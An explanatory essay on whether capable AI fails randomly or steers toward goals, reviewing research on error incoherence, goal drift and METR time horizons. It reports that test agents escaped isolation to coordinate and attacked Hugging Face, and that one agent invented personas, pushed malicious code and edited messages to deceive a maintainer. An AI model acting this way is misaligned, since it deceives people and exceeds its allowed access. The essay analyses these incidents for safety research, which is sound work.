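GPT-4o's flattery was consistent, so someone could have guessed its direction in advance. Many other AI mistakes are harder to predict. A language model picks its words partly at random, so if you ask it the same hard question ten times, it may be right six times and wrong in three different ways. Such mistakes look more like the chaotic effects of a butterfly flapping its wings than the effects of optimizing for a goal. If most mistakes by capable AI are like this, there is less reason to expect an AI to reliably pursue a goal that nobody intended.

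Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI models' error is systematic and how much is random. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

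### The hot mess theory

The idea goes back to 2023, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, questioned the common assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would be very single-minded. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine themselves. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that greater intelligence makes an agent more of a "hot mess", meaning that its behaviour tends to be less coherent.

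He tested this on 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working toward a PhD. A few of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Some of the others ranked the list by intelligence and the rest by coherence, and neither group knew what he was looking for. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

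The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so it isn't clear what the coherence raters were ranking. Sohl-Dickstein pointed this out himself, and added that a more intelligent creature may seem less coherent only because we understand fewer of its reasons.

He also conceded that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies coherently falls by half, it becomes five times as effective. One critic made the same point by noting that amoebas may well be more single-minded than people, yet people can still kill them with bleach.

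### Bias and variance

Hägele and his co-authors replaced the rankings with a measurement. Suppose that a town needs 100 tonnes of grain and leaves the order to an AI. One system orders 108 tonnes half the time and 112 the other half. A second system orders 92 half the time and 112 the other half. Both miss by 8 tonnes half the time and by 12 the other half, so they have the same average squared error:

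(8² + 12²) / 2 = 104

The first system's orders average 110 and vary by 2 on either side. The second system's orders average 102 and vary by 10 on either side. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. The error of 104 is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 100 + 4 for the first system and 4 + 100 for the second.

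*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, about 4% for the first system and 96% for the second. A system at 0% makes the same mistake every time, while the mistakes of a system at 100% scatter around the right answer without bias.

### What Hägele and colleagues did

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models of several sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the summer of 2025, these were leading reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Newer models have since replaced them.

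The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA and exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, fixing real software bugs, with automatic tests to check the fixes. Finally, they answered questions about safety, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt included one of ten different sets of example questions, and the model answered each question three times with each set.

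Multiple-choice answers are letters, which can't be averaged in the ordinary way, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split that works with probabilities. For the main results, they asked the commercial models how likely each option was to be correct. They also ran the usual format, where the model picks a letter, and got similar results.

Their most robust finding is that, in every test, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

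Models tend to think longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their errors are less consistent when they reason longer. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. On GPQA, the two halves were almost equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the half with more reasoning. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed a similar pattern. Giving models a bigger reasoning budget, however, made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

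Averaging several answers helped more. In a test using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. In the grain example, averaging 25 of the second system's orders would cut its variance from 100 to 4 and its error-incoherence from 96% to 50%.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues found a similar drop in consistency on the hardest questions with Google's Gemma 3 models but not with Meta's Llama 3.

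Bigger models still had less bias and less variance even on the hardest questions, but on those questions variance fell more slowly than bias. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger model has a squared bias of 12.5 and a variance of 25. Total error falls from 100 to 37.5, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 67%.

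Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer. An ordinary program descended a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, and the models learned to predict its steps from 20,000 recorded descents. Each model then tried to descend from each of 4,096 starting points by following its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers think the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

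Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what people wanted. They thought the second source was negligible in their tests, where the right answer was known. But they worry that where developers specify the objective badly, this second kind of bias would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable. GPT-4o's flattery was probably an error of this kind, since the model had learned quite well what its raters rewarded. So even if the hot mess theory is true, proxies are still a concern, and Hägele and colleagues say developers should worry relatively more about them.

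### Objections to the ratio

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent, although it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

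A commenter replied that nobody is interested in the coherence of rocks, because the paper is about highly capable systems. That is fair, and Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a ratio to separate the kind of error from its frequency. But the first example is a highly capable system, and its score is almost no help in judging how dangerous it is.

The problem is worse in multiple-choice tests. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the published scoring code on some invented answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and was right once, scored only 0.125. When each attempt is a single letter, the score for a whole test is roughly

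(answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (answers that are wrong)

Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer to five of them every time, and it gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. Of its 100 answers, 60 are wrong and 10 differ from its usual answer to the question, so its score is 10/60, or about 17%. A larger model always gets the first five questions right and gets each of the others right nine times out of ten. It gives only 5 wrong answers, all of which differ from its usual answer, so its score is 5/5, or 100%, even though it changes its answer half as often as the small model and makes one-twelfth as many errors. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the apparent trend with model size.

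One could defend the ratio even here, because the larger model's few remaining errors really are sporadic. But the example shows that bias on a knowledge test usually comes from ignorance. The essay makes this point about the small models that imitated an optimizer, which missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't find it, and nobody would say they had a different goal. If bias falls because a model has learned more chemistry, we haven't learned anything about its goals.

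The critics also think Hägele and colleagues made too much of the results on size. In the results for Gemma 3 on one test, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth, and some of the rises for Qwen3 look like noise. The original abstract said that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". The essay concedes that this is technically true, but calls the results mixed at best. (A commenter pointed out that the researchers' own announcement had described the relationship as inconsistent.)

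The finding about length has held up better, but people disagree about what it means. One commenter thought it was trivial because harder tasks lead to more ordinary mistakes of every kind, while there is no reason for misaligned goals to become more common at the same rate. Another critic questioned the comparison between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. A short argument can perhaps make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, no matter who was answering. So even if the correlation is real, we can't conclude from it that long reasoning makes models erratic.

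### Is an optimizer improbable?

Hägele and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect random errors. A language model writing text is a dynamical system, like Lorenz's convection equations. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being an optimizer.

This argument proves too much, as the essay points out by quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Developers train a system toward what they want rather than picking one at random. Similarly, almost no starting value in the chaotic map stays at 0.75 forever, but an operator can use tiny nudges to hold it there for as long as she likes.

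A more modest version of the claim is that AI systems won't act as coherent optimizers unless somebody works hard to make them do so. This is probably true, but AI companies are doing that work because customers want systems that can finish long and difficult tasks.

The best case for the paper's relevance came from a commenter under the essay. If a capable system had the wrong goal, we should expect it to fail in much the same way each time, because it could identify the best way to pursue that goal and would usually have no reason to do anything else. A system that kept picking new goals at random would undo its own work. Inconsistent errors are therefore evidence against a system being highly capable and having a wrong goal. But the commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would describe the results as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion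 than to scheming.

The essay's author replied that a deceptive system would look friendly but "incoherent" while anyone was measuring it. This seems right, and it applies to most of these tests even if the system isn't deceptive. An AI that wanted to control the world would have no obvious reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its errors there would be unintended. The questions about disconnection are more relevant. In one case, which Hägele and colleagues picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. That is good evidence that it had no settled answer to that question, though a model's answer to a questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what it would do.

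### The concession

One of the researchers replied to the criticisms beneath the essay, accepting that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the team hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

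The change of name matters because a person can be incoherent in the ordinary sense without ever changing their answer. Suppose someone believes that half of all days are windy, and that it rains on 50% of windy days and 10% of the others. Those beliefs imply a 30% chance of rain. If the person says 40% every time you ask, their beliefs contradict each other, but their answers have no variance. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses this kind of check on the probability judgments of recent models. It words some of the questions in three ways, to separate contradictions that persist across wordings from those that appear only in some.

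Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper and the blog post. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* has the older claim that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract makes this claim about the models' failures instead. In the blog post, they changed the description of their results from "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence". They also added a paragraph on the limits of their framework, which needs a well-defined right answer and so is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals.

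The revised abstract keeps the main conclusion, a prediction that AI is more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The tests support only a narrower claim, that the failures of mid-2025 reasoning models tended to be less consistent on longer tasks.

### Later measurements

The re-analysis by Graham and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication. They applied four other measures to the original data for the three open families of models on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: how spread out the answers are, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the model's usual answer, and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and they fell on GPQA too.

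These results don't contradict the original ones. The larger models changed their answers less often, but those changes accounted for a larger share of their few errors. The first finding is the relevant one for judging how reliably a model gives the same answer.

Graham and colleagues also argue that varying answers needn't be a sign of incoherence, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. They cite an experiment in which researchers made models choose between saving people from different countries. The models seemed to have preferences that held only some of the time, but when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

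So they wrote 175 questions that should have only one reading and on which a model shouldn't be indifferent, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to each of 16 ordinary commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The commercial models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

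These results are evidence about 2026 models, but they don't test the original finding about length. Graham and colleagues switched reasoning off in most of the models that have it and used a low setting for the rest, and none of the models had to carry out a long task. They also chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and they say a good score doesn't prove a model coherent. The score doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, so a model that gave the same terrible advice 20 times would score perfectly.

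They found much more contradiction in models that researchers had trained to misbehave in some narrow way. When asked 20 times who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position each time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Asked about unintended goals, that version said in one answer that it always strove for maximum power, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place, whatever it took. On average it held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. It had also become worse at mathematics, so part of this inconsistency may be due to lost ability. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data made two other such models about as consistent as normal ones, though only in a small number of trials.

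Researchers often use models like these as stand-ins for a misaligned AI. If such a model's output expresses a desire for power in one answer and gives a different account of the model in the next, the first answer is poor evidence of a goal. The model could still do systematic harm if enough people used it, for the same reason that a slight bias in a popular chatbot can.

### Random errors and reliable ends

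The number of copies also matters for error-incoherence, which depends on whether we look at one decision or at many together. Suppose that 1,000 towns use the second grain system, and that its errors in different towns are independent. It orders 2 tonnes too many per town on average, so the total will be about 2,000 tonnes too high, give or take about 320. Variance makes up 96% of the squared error in any one town but only 2% in the total, where the rest is squared bias. A high score for one decision therefore doesn't rule out a systematic effect on society.

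A high error-incoherence score doesn't rule out steering either. The score depends on the outcome, so two quite different ways of fixing a bug both count as perfect if they pass the tests. When the outcomes do differ, they may still all be very close to the target, as with the models that learned to walk downhill. These models always took the step they assigned the highest probability, so the variation came from where they started and not from chance in the model. The larger ones ended closer to the bottom, but scatter made up more of the little error that remained. They were therefore better optimizing systems by Flint's definition, even though their error-incoherence was higher.

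Sometimes variation is part of the skill. A commenter on the essay noted that the best strategy in many games is to act at random. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably varies more from hand to hand than one who never bluffs, and will probably win more money.

Random errors can also be easier to overcome than systematic ones. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt, and can tell when it has succeeded, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake every time will never succeed. Being able to succeed by retrying makes an AI more useful as an assistant, but it would equally help an AI pursue a goal that people didn't want it to have.

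Hägele and colleagues reply, in effect, that real-world actions often can't be retried. Averaging many answers works on an exam, but nobody can reset a power plant and run it again. They also point out that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

Correcting random errors during a task can keep them from accumulating. Suppose that each step adds a random error of typical size 1. After 100 uncorrected steps, the total error is typically about 10. If the system instead detects its accumulated error before each step and removes half of it, the error stays at about 1.2 however long the task goes on. The system needs feedback to do this, but it doesn't need to restart the task.

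Of the paper's findings, the one about length bears most directly on premise 4. The models' longer attempts at a software task ended much less consistently than their shorter ones, which should not have happened if the models had been good at noticing and undoing their own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that models answered more accurately once somebody had removed the failed branches from their reasoning. This suggests that the models recovered poorly from wrong turns. The models of mid-2025 seem to have been fairly weak controllers over long tasks, at least when they worked with simple tools and without help. Their developers regard this as a defect and have been trying to fix it.

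## Whether current AI agents steer outcomes strongly enough

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C whatever the weather, but it stops when someone who wants a colder room unplugs it. Whether it steers "to a sufficient degree", as premise 4 requires of AI, depends on what it has to withstand.

### What would be enough

To judge how strongly a system steers, we need to know how often it reaches the same end in repeated runs, which disturbances it recovers from, and whether it still succeeds when someone tries to stop it. The answers mean little unless we also state the time period and domain. A thermostat, for example, can control the temperature of one room very well for years, as long as nobody works against it.

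An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Steering can be local, as when an agent rewrites a program until it passes its tests, or global, as it would be if an AI steered a society's future toward some target while people resisted. Local steering is enough to distinguish an agent from a butterfly in some domain, but an argument that AI will take control of the future requires global steering.

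Evidence for the local claim has some bearing on the global one, because any large plan is made up of smaller tasks. But an agent that completes most small tasks can still fail at nearly every large plan. Suppose a plan has 30 stages, all of which must succeed, and the agent can't repair a failure. If it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, the whole plan works about once in 800 attempts. At 99% per stage, it works about 74% of the time. An opponent who learns from each stage would lower both figures.

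### Trying and being able

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does. For each level of success the system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices. The better that policy predicts them, the less likely the system's success is an accident.

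In the earlier example of driving to the airport, the route has ten junctions and the goal is to make as many correct turns as possible. A driver who turns correctly nine times in ten is about 0.53 bits more predictable at each junction than a coin toss, so the trip scores about 5.3 bits. A perfect driver scores 10 and a driver who tosses coins scores 0. A driver who gets every turn wrong also scores 10, unless we use the adjustment MacDermott and colleagues describe, which makes scores negative for anyone who does worse than chance.

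A driver who badly wants to reach the airport but doesn't know the city may score 0 too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from being able. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent's abilities allow − random performance)

so an agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, however modest they are.

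In one of the tests, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder measures every block several times. With four blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives an average tower of 15 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is its gain over random picking divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less well and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

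Everitt and his co-authors tested what each model could do on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating one block's height. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. In some tasks they replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with five or fewer blocks. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate a height reasonably well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Motivational prompts helped only a little.

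These results are from March and April 2025, and they leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. They also don't measure how strongly an agent steers outcomes. An agent's gain over random behaviour is defined as its goal-directedness multiplied by the gain its abilities allow, so a more capable agent can score lower on goal-directedness and still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein conceded the same point about coherence.

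A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tests how an agent copes with changes to its environment. The agent performed about as well when the changes left the task equally hard, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But it did worse as the task got harder, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. This pattern fits an agent that does steer toward its goal but is fairly easy to disrupt.

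### Staying on course

An agent might also begin with one goal and end up pursuing another, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) had agents work for a while, then put them under pressure to depart from their instructions. Stating the goal forcefully almost eliminated drift in one setting, but it wasn't enough when agents had to switch from one goal to another partway through.

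One possible explanation was that the instructions were too far back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier work with a single long message that repeated one token, and drift scores were low. They then kept the user's messages but repeatedly replaced the agent's replies with random sentences. Scores were higher, and the models that drifted most tended to be those that had drifted most in the original experiment. So the agents seem to have drifted mainly because they continued patterns in what they had just read.

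*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes newer agents running a hedge fund in a simulated stock market, told to maximise profit. They mostly kept to this goal under direct pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it.

In Flint's terms, these agents recover well from one kind of disturbance but badly from another. An agent that joins a project halfway through may therefore pursue whatever goal the previous agent had drifted toward. This makes it less plausible that an AI would hold a single goal for years, at least if it keeps handing its work to successors.

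*Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent that resists goal drift may also be hard for people to correct. Developers want agents that stay on task for days, but the same ability would help those agents pursue a mistaken goal just as well.

### How long a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of what agents can finish. Its researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They give each model six attempts at each task, then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which that predicted chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually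 several times shorter than a person's.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, which had few very long tasks that could distinguish it from a better model. The fasterplease newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives a figure of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the longest horizon METR thinks it can measure reliably. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

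Those two figures are consistent with an agent running the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. On this assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

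The picture can't be quite right, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chances depended heavily on which task it got, and less on luck. This matters for the test of repeated runs, because it means that near the limit of its ability the agent reached the required result dependably on some tasks and couldn't be relied on for others of the same length. (A record of passes and failures doesn't reveal whether the failures resembled each other, so it doesn't settle how far the underlying errors were random.)

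The horizon estimates also depend on how METR analyses the data. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and warned that analysis choices matter more as models approach the upper limit of what the test can measure.

A more serious limit here is that the tasks leave out features of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* includes METR's own list of the differences. None of the tasks involves other agents, whether as colleagues or as competitors. Few of them punish mistakes or make the model economise on a scarce resource, and a computer can score them all. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can steer through long tasks in a cooperative environment, but they are no evidence about what happens when someone opposes them.

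In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

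The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming. Success at steering a society seems much harder to check. A campaign to change a country's laws may take ten years, and even afterwards people disagree about what caused the result.

### What happens in real offices

Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much worse on everyday research work than on benchmarks. Using figures that OpenAI published in September and updated in November 2026, Naam estimates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. That estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. The task lengths he extrapolates from a general index of AI capability are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times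 Google's.

Some of the gap comes from the units, because METR's human experts were new to each task. Naam reports an estimate that someone who already knew the work might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from 33 or 41 to about three or four, which is still large.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, extrapolating METR's chart overstates how soon agents can work alone for long periods. At METR's earlier rate of doubling about every four months, a 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in roughly 28 months. Nobody knows whether the horizon on messy tasks will grow at a similar pace or fall further behind.

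### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Benchmarks can't tell us how agents behave against people who don't want them to succeed. In 2026 several accidents provided some evidence. The largest took place in July, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. (Words such as "believed" here refer to the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.)

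OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In a sense, the attack served the agents' task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Many of the agents had been given one of these and tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

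OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist. This great amount of optimization pressure produced little optimization power. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period Wijk and his colleagues studied.

The 700 attackers are not independent pieces of evidence, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, many had similar tasks, and they were reading each other's messages. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined it, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. This resembles the inherited drift in the trading simulation. It could also reflect training,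 since an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to cooperate with other agents in some circumstances.

The events before the attack are better evidence that the behaviour recurs. Agents had used a similar message board in June. On 6 July, while investigating an outage, OpenAI wiped it and replaced the system that hosted it. New agents started work on 7 July, and by the following evening they had set up two more boards, about five hours apart. The agent that set up the second didn't know about the first. Different runs thus arrived at the same intermediate aim after a disturbance, at least two of them separately.

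Several agents also looked for other ways in when Hugging Face's systems rejected them as bots. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help the other agents. An agent optimizing only for its own score would have no reason to do this, so the group is arguably a better candidate for an optimizing system than any single agent.

A large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and his colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out only the remaining agents, the next day. Some of those still running noticed that they had lost access and waited for it to return. But OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, which the investigation did not cover, so we can't conclude from the incident that agents give up when they lose access.

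The investigation has an unusual weakness, which is that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much for three people to read. They caught the agents making mistakes and worried that the agents' summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

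### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

A second incident that July was much smaller. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, 19 times in all.

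Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by other models. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

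That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project in order to complete its exercise. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the deception was a by-product of persistently looking for a way to finish.

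In some runs, badly written instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly, so the impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. AISI also can't tell whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real or part of the exercise.

This is the clearest published case of an agent adjusting its behaviour in response to a person who was blocking it. The agent still failed, because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who was suspicious of other files opened them in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, and its staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing the problem on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun as early as 25 July, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

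The disclosure was one of two that independent testers made on the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes both as part of a growing series of cases in which agents took unsanctioned action during cybersecurity tests. These tests are unusual because they reward breaking into systems, and testers often turn safeguards off to see what a model can do. The 21% rate is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an ordinary task such as booking flights.

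Together with the benchmarks, these incidents strongly support the local claim. Unlike a butterfly's wingbeat, the agents of 2026 pursue a result over many steps and find new routes when the first is blocked, and they do so often enough that testers should plan for it.

### Capability and power

The global claim needs more than this, because an agent that is very good at tasks may still have little control over the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument in terms of power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and knowledge. The essay concludes that AI safety efforts should concentrate on preventing capabilities from turning into power, for instance by monitoring systems and limiting what they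 can do without approval.

The incidents partly support them. The agent in AISI's test needed a stranger's consent to get its code accepted, and cleverness wasn't enough to get it. The agents at OpenAI ran on computers they didn't control, and most of the agents ceased to exist when their runs ended. These agents could keep trying only while somebody paid to run them, whereas a human criminal whose plan fails can try again next year.

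The incidents also show that capable agents can gain power that nobody decided to give them. Nobody at OpenAI gave the agents access to Hugging Face. The agents found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Limiting what an agent may do is therefore not enough if it can exploit other people's mistakes, which are very common. Better agents will presumably find more of these mistakes, although they can also help people fix them first.

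However, people deliberately give AI systems much of their power. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

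If METR is roughly right, AI is already having a large systematic effect on how fast AI develops. This is happening with the help of the people in charge, who choose the goals and can stop the work, so it isn't evidence that an AI could steer outcomes against resistance. But relying on AI this way does reduce the resistance an AI would face, because a company whose research depends on its agents will find it harder to switch them off and will have less time to examine each new model before that model starts helping to build the next.
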